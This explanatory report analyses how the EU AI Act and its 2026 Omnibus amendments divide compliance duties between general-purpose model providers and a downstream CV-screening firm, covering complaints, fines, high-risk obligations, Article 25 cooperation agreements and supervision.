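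The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to complain. The CV-screening firm completes a form in any official EU language, signs it and emails it to the AI Office. It must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the claim. The most useful evidence would probably be its dated request, the company's reply and a list of the missing Annex XII items. A complaint can concern any of the model provider's duties in Articles 53 to 55, so the firm could also report a missing training summary.

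A firm that is still choosing a model may not be able to use the complaint channel. Article 53 protects firms that "intend to integrate" a model, but Article 89 gives the right to complain to "downstream providers", which the Act defines as providers of a system that integrates a model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, a separate service for complaints about AI systems, also describes the downstream channel as being for systems that already contain another provider's model. A model provider could refuse documentation to a prospective customer that has no clear right to complain about the refusal.

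Complaining also carries a commercial risk for the CV-screening firm, because it has to give its name and its product does not work without the supplier it would be accusing. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the case.

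The AI Office can follow up a complaint by demanding information from the model company. If the Commission finds that the company infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. The Commission must hear the company before fining it. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

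The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes from the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

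*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that observers expected the AI Office to begin enforcement with safety and security, so missing documentation may not be its first concern. The Commission's page on the downstream channel mentions no complaint received or decided. However, the AI Office handles complaints confidentially, so outsiders might not hear of one unless it led to a public decision.

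At best, a complaint could lead the model company to hand over the missing documentation, because the AI Office raises the matter informally or because the company fears a fine. But Article 89 does not require the AI Office to open a case or to answer by a deadline, and it does not give the complaining firm compensation or a share of any fine. A pending complaint also does not postpone the firm's own high-risk duties. If the CV-screening firm wants guaranteed answers, advance notice of model changes or damages for a supplier's failure, it has to negotiate them in a contract, such as the written agreements covered by Article 25(4).

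## What downstream providers must do, and how the 2026 amendments divide responsibility

A downstream provider is responsible for its finished product, even if it knows little about the model inside. Some duties apply regardless of what the product does. The firm may not market a system for a prohibited practice, and it must take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI made clear that the firm does not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of knowledge.

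Article 50's two transparency duties for providers took effect on 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If a system generates text, images, audio or video, the provider must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking duty does not cover systems that only help with standard editing.

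The provider of a CV-screening tool that returns only scores has few duties under Article 50. If the tool also writes a paragraph explaining each score, the marking duty probably applies. If it interviews applicants in a chat window, the provider must ensure they are told they are talking to software. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer will have to inform applicants that the tool is helping to decide about them.

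The Omnibus's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material can apply even to firms that don't intend such output. A firm that builds an image app on another company's model breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material and the app lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards mentioned in the recitals include data cleaning and refusal training, which the model company mostly controls, and filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which the downstream firm can add itself.

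### What high-risk status adds

Article 16 lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, which apply to providers of recruitment tools from December 2027. Before launch, the CV-screening firm must set up a quality management system, write technical documentation, assess the tool's conformity, sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. Recruitment tools do not need an assessment by an outside body. After launch, the firm must keep its records, monitor the tool, correct faults and report serious incidents.

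The Act lets a provider treat some listed systems as not high-risk, for example if they only perform a preparatory task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants from their personal data almost certainly profiles them.

The technical requirements apply to the tool as a whole, including a model that the firm did not make. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, worked out what suppliers may need to contribute:

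| Requirement | The CV-screening firm's task | What it may need from the model company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find and reduce risks to applicants throughout the tool's life | Risks already identified, measures taken, scope of testing |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | Data quality checks, known gaps, results of bias assessments |
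| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Make the tool log events automatically | Access to logs on the model company's servers |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and maintain it | Average performance, how it varies, what makes it worse, known vulnerabilities |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse evidence from use | Notice of changes, new risks and patches |
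| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report and investigate them | Incidents in other products that use the same model |

Most of the right-hand column goes beyond the Annex XII documentation. The firm can measure the accuracy of its finished tool without help, as Schnurr accepts, but the supplier's results would make it easier to find out why the tool fails.

The Omnibus gives smaller firms some relief, including a simplified documentation form that the Commission must produce. It also still allows providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or disability, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or accesses the data. A firm that reaches its model through an API would struggle to meet this condition, because testing the tool means sending applications to the model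 company. The firm could keep the sensitive labels on its own computers and send only the CVs, but many CVs reveal the same facts.

### Two routes to the same duties

A firm that builds its own system on a model is the system's provider from the start. This applies to the CV-screening firm if the API it uses supplies only a model.

A firm can also start from a finished general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant. Under Article 25(1)(c), the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. A second CERRE paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), treats a tool much like the CV-screening firm's as this kind of case. A company licenses a chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs through an API, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has changed the system's purpose,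 even if it has made no technical changes.

A firm takes on all the Article 16 duties by either route, but the route affects what its supplier owes it. A firm that repurposes a system can ask the system's original provider for help under Article 25(2), while a firm that builds on a model has to rely on Article 53 and Article 25(4). An API customer may not be able to tell which route it has taken, because an API can supply more than the model alone.

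Employers can become providers by the second route without meaning to, for example when a personnel department sets up a general assistant to rank candidates. Schnurr finds it less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when staff rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. A low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many organisations that bought an ordinary office tool into providers of high-risk systems, while a high threshold would exempt employers whose staff merely copy the assistant's comparison into their own ranking. The question is harder still for AI agents, which may start evaluating applicants as part of a broader task that nobody described as recruitment.

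### When a change counts as substantial

Article 25(1) also makes a firm the provider if it puts its own name on another company's high-risk system or makes a "substantial modification" to one. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. The test does not depend on training compute, so new instructions or a new data source can be enough.

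Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The case is harder to classify if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.

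The CV-screening firm is more likely to face another of Schnurr's cases, in which a vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. If the model company retires the old version, the firm has to switch, and the rankings may change. Whether it must then repeat the conformity assessment depends largely on whether the first assessment covered such a switch. A broad first assessment saves work later, but the firm would have to set limits in advance for a model it has not seen. If the tool was on the market before December 2027, the switch could also count as the significant design change that brings the tool under the high-risk rules.

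Schnurr wants the test to exclude routine updates so that firms are not afraid to improve their products. Because many small updates could add up to a large change, Schnurr also suggests a periodic check of their combined effect.

### Article 25 before and after the Omnibus

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an online copy of the article as of late July 2026, marks amendments to two paragraphs. The table also includes the related change to the fines in Article 99.

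| | 2024 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2: what the original provider of a system owes the firm that takes over | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | The same, including, where relevant, documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing |
| Opt-out from paragraph 2 | Available to a provider that clearly rules out changing its system into a high-risk one | Still available |
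| Paragraph 4: supplies that require a written agreement | AI systems, tools, services, components and processes | The same, plus AI models |
| Open-source exception to paragraph 4 | Does not cover general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaching paragraphs 2 and 4 | Not listed in Article 99(4) | Listed |

The new list in paragraph 2 gives a repurposing firm specific information to request. One item, "known limitations and failure modes", is close to the information that the CV-screening firm needs and Annex XII omits. But a supplier can avoid all the obligations in paragraph 2 by stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't specify where this statement must appear or whether the supplier must back it with technical safeguards.

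Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. Adding "AI model" probably clarifies the paragraph more than it extends it. The 2024 text already excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exception, which would have been pointless if the paragraph did not apply to models.

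Paragraph 4 has no opt-out like the one in paragraph 2. As Schnurr notes, this makes it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk changes must still cooperate when a customer uses its system as a component. The article's protection for trade secrets also mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3. For paragraph 4, suppliers have to rely on Recital 88, which carries less weight than an article.

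The treatment of open models fits badly with the exemption in Article 53(2). The developer of an exempt model owes the CV-screening firm no standard documentation, yet paragraph 4, read literally, requires the developer to sign an individual agreement with the firm. A developer whose model thousands of strangers have downloaded could hardly sign one for every high-risk product that uses it.

Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules, so the CV-screening firm cannot invoke it before December 2027. If the firm launches the tool before then to benefit from the grace period, it probably cannot demand an agreement until it significantly changes the tool's design.

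### What Parliament asked for and what survived

The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal did not change paragraph 2, but Parliament pushed to strengthen it. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 12 March that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to model providers and to make breaches punishable.

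The European Parliament's committee report of that month added to paragraph 2 the providers of models contained in high-risk systems. These providers would have had to supply documentation, disclose failure modes and give reasonable access for testing. The plenary approved the committees' amendments on 26 March, according to MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, records 569 votes in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions.

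The list of three items survived in a softer form, as did the fines, but paragraph 2 no longer names model providers. The final law names AI models in paragraph 4 instead. The committees had not proposed to amend that paragraph, so the change was probably a compromise with the member states. The change matters to the CV-screening firm because paragraph 4 has no list of minimum contents. Parliament's version would have entitled the firm to information about failure modes. Under the final version, the firm has to negotiate for that information with a much larger company.

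Article 99(4) now covers breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, an unofficial copy of the 2024 text, gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for model providers. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies.

Parliament wanted the fines to cover "third parties, including providers of general purpose AI models", but the final text refers to "providers and operators". A model company is a provider under the Act's definition, so it still appears liable. A company that only supplies labelled data may not be, because the Act's definition of an operator does not include such suppliers. The CV-screening firm can also be fined because paragraph 4 binds both sides. If the model company refuses to sign, neither has the agreement the law requires.

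### Who supervises the product

Most downstream providers answer to a national market surveillance authority. Under the amended Article 75, however, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model in it. The exceptions include regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. Recruitment is not an exception, so if the model company launched its own CV-screening tool, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the independent firm selling a nearly identical product.

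The AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also fine these companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions not listed in Article 99(4). A national authority that suspects an infringement can refer the matter to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act. Employers that use the model company's tool remain under national supervision unless they belong to the same corporate group as that company. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

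Rejected applicants receive nothing from these fines. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive requires software producers to compensate people harmed by defects, without proof of fault. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant the tool wrongly rejected would usually have to rely on other laws.

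### How far a supplier's duty should reach

The main dispute about paragraph 4 is whether the duty covers suppliers that have no direct dealings with the high-risk provider. In the CERRE paper on information sharing, Schnurr proposes limiting it to suppliers that have a contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information would then pass along the supply chain. If the CV-screening firm rented its model through a cloud company, it would send its questions to the cloud company, which would pass them to the model company.

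Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that includes both papers. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the papers' content. Microsoft has an interest in the answer, since it sells other companies' models through its cloud and builds products on them.

The argument for the limit is partly practical. A model company may not know that a customer's customer is ranking job applicants, and the firm doing the ranking may not know every company whose technology it relies on. An AI agent may choose a web service while it is running, which leaves no opportunity for a written agreement. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk providers if the duty is too broad or uncertain, though the paper offers no evidence that any have.

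Schnurr concedes that paragraph 4 mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, which seems to favour direct exchange. The paragraph does not entitle the cloud company to demand answers from the model company, so the chain would depend on whatever contracts they had with each other. Recital 88 gives the proposal some support, because it describes inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system.

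The proposal would also weaken paragraph 4 for models in particular. Suppliers could opt out by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. The legislators did not write this opt-out into paragraph 4. Developers of downloadable models would rarely owe anything, since they seldom have a contract about a particular product, even though the law expressly excludes general-purpose models from the open-source exception. Schnurr's limit makes good sense for a search engine that an agent happens to consult, but it is harder to justify for a model that does the ranking.

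The suppliers' other main concern is secrecy. They may regard performance figures, source code and model parameters as commercially sensitive, and attackers could exploit details of a model's weaknesses. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing test results under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. Giving material to a regulator would need further guidance, because paragraph 4 requires suppliers to help the provider, not the authorities.

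Schnurr would let suppliers decline requests unrelated to a specific legal duty, and would allow broader requests for inputs that have a greater effect on the product's risks. The second criterion favours the CV-screening firm, whose tool depends almost entirely on the model.

Teichmann (2026) would allocate duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability instead of by contract. Under these criteria, both companies would have duties for the CV-screening tool. The model company controls the model and is better able to examine it, the screening firm can better foresee how a bad ranking would affect applicants, and both earn money from the product. *Regulating AI Agents*, published in March 2026, before the final amendments to Article 25, found that information gaps remained.

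The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, but the Act sets no deadline, and in June 2026 Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms, available free of charge, but it does not have to, and it could not force a supplier to accept them.
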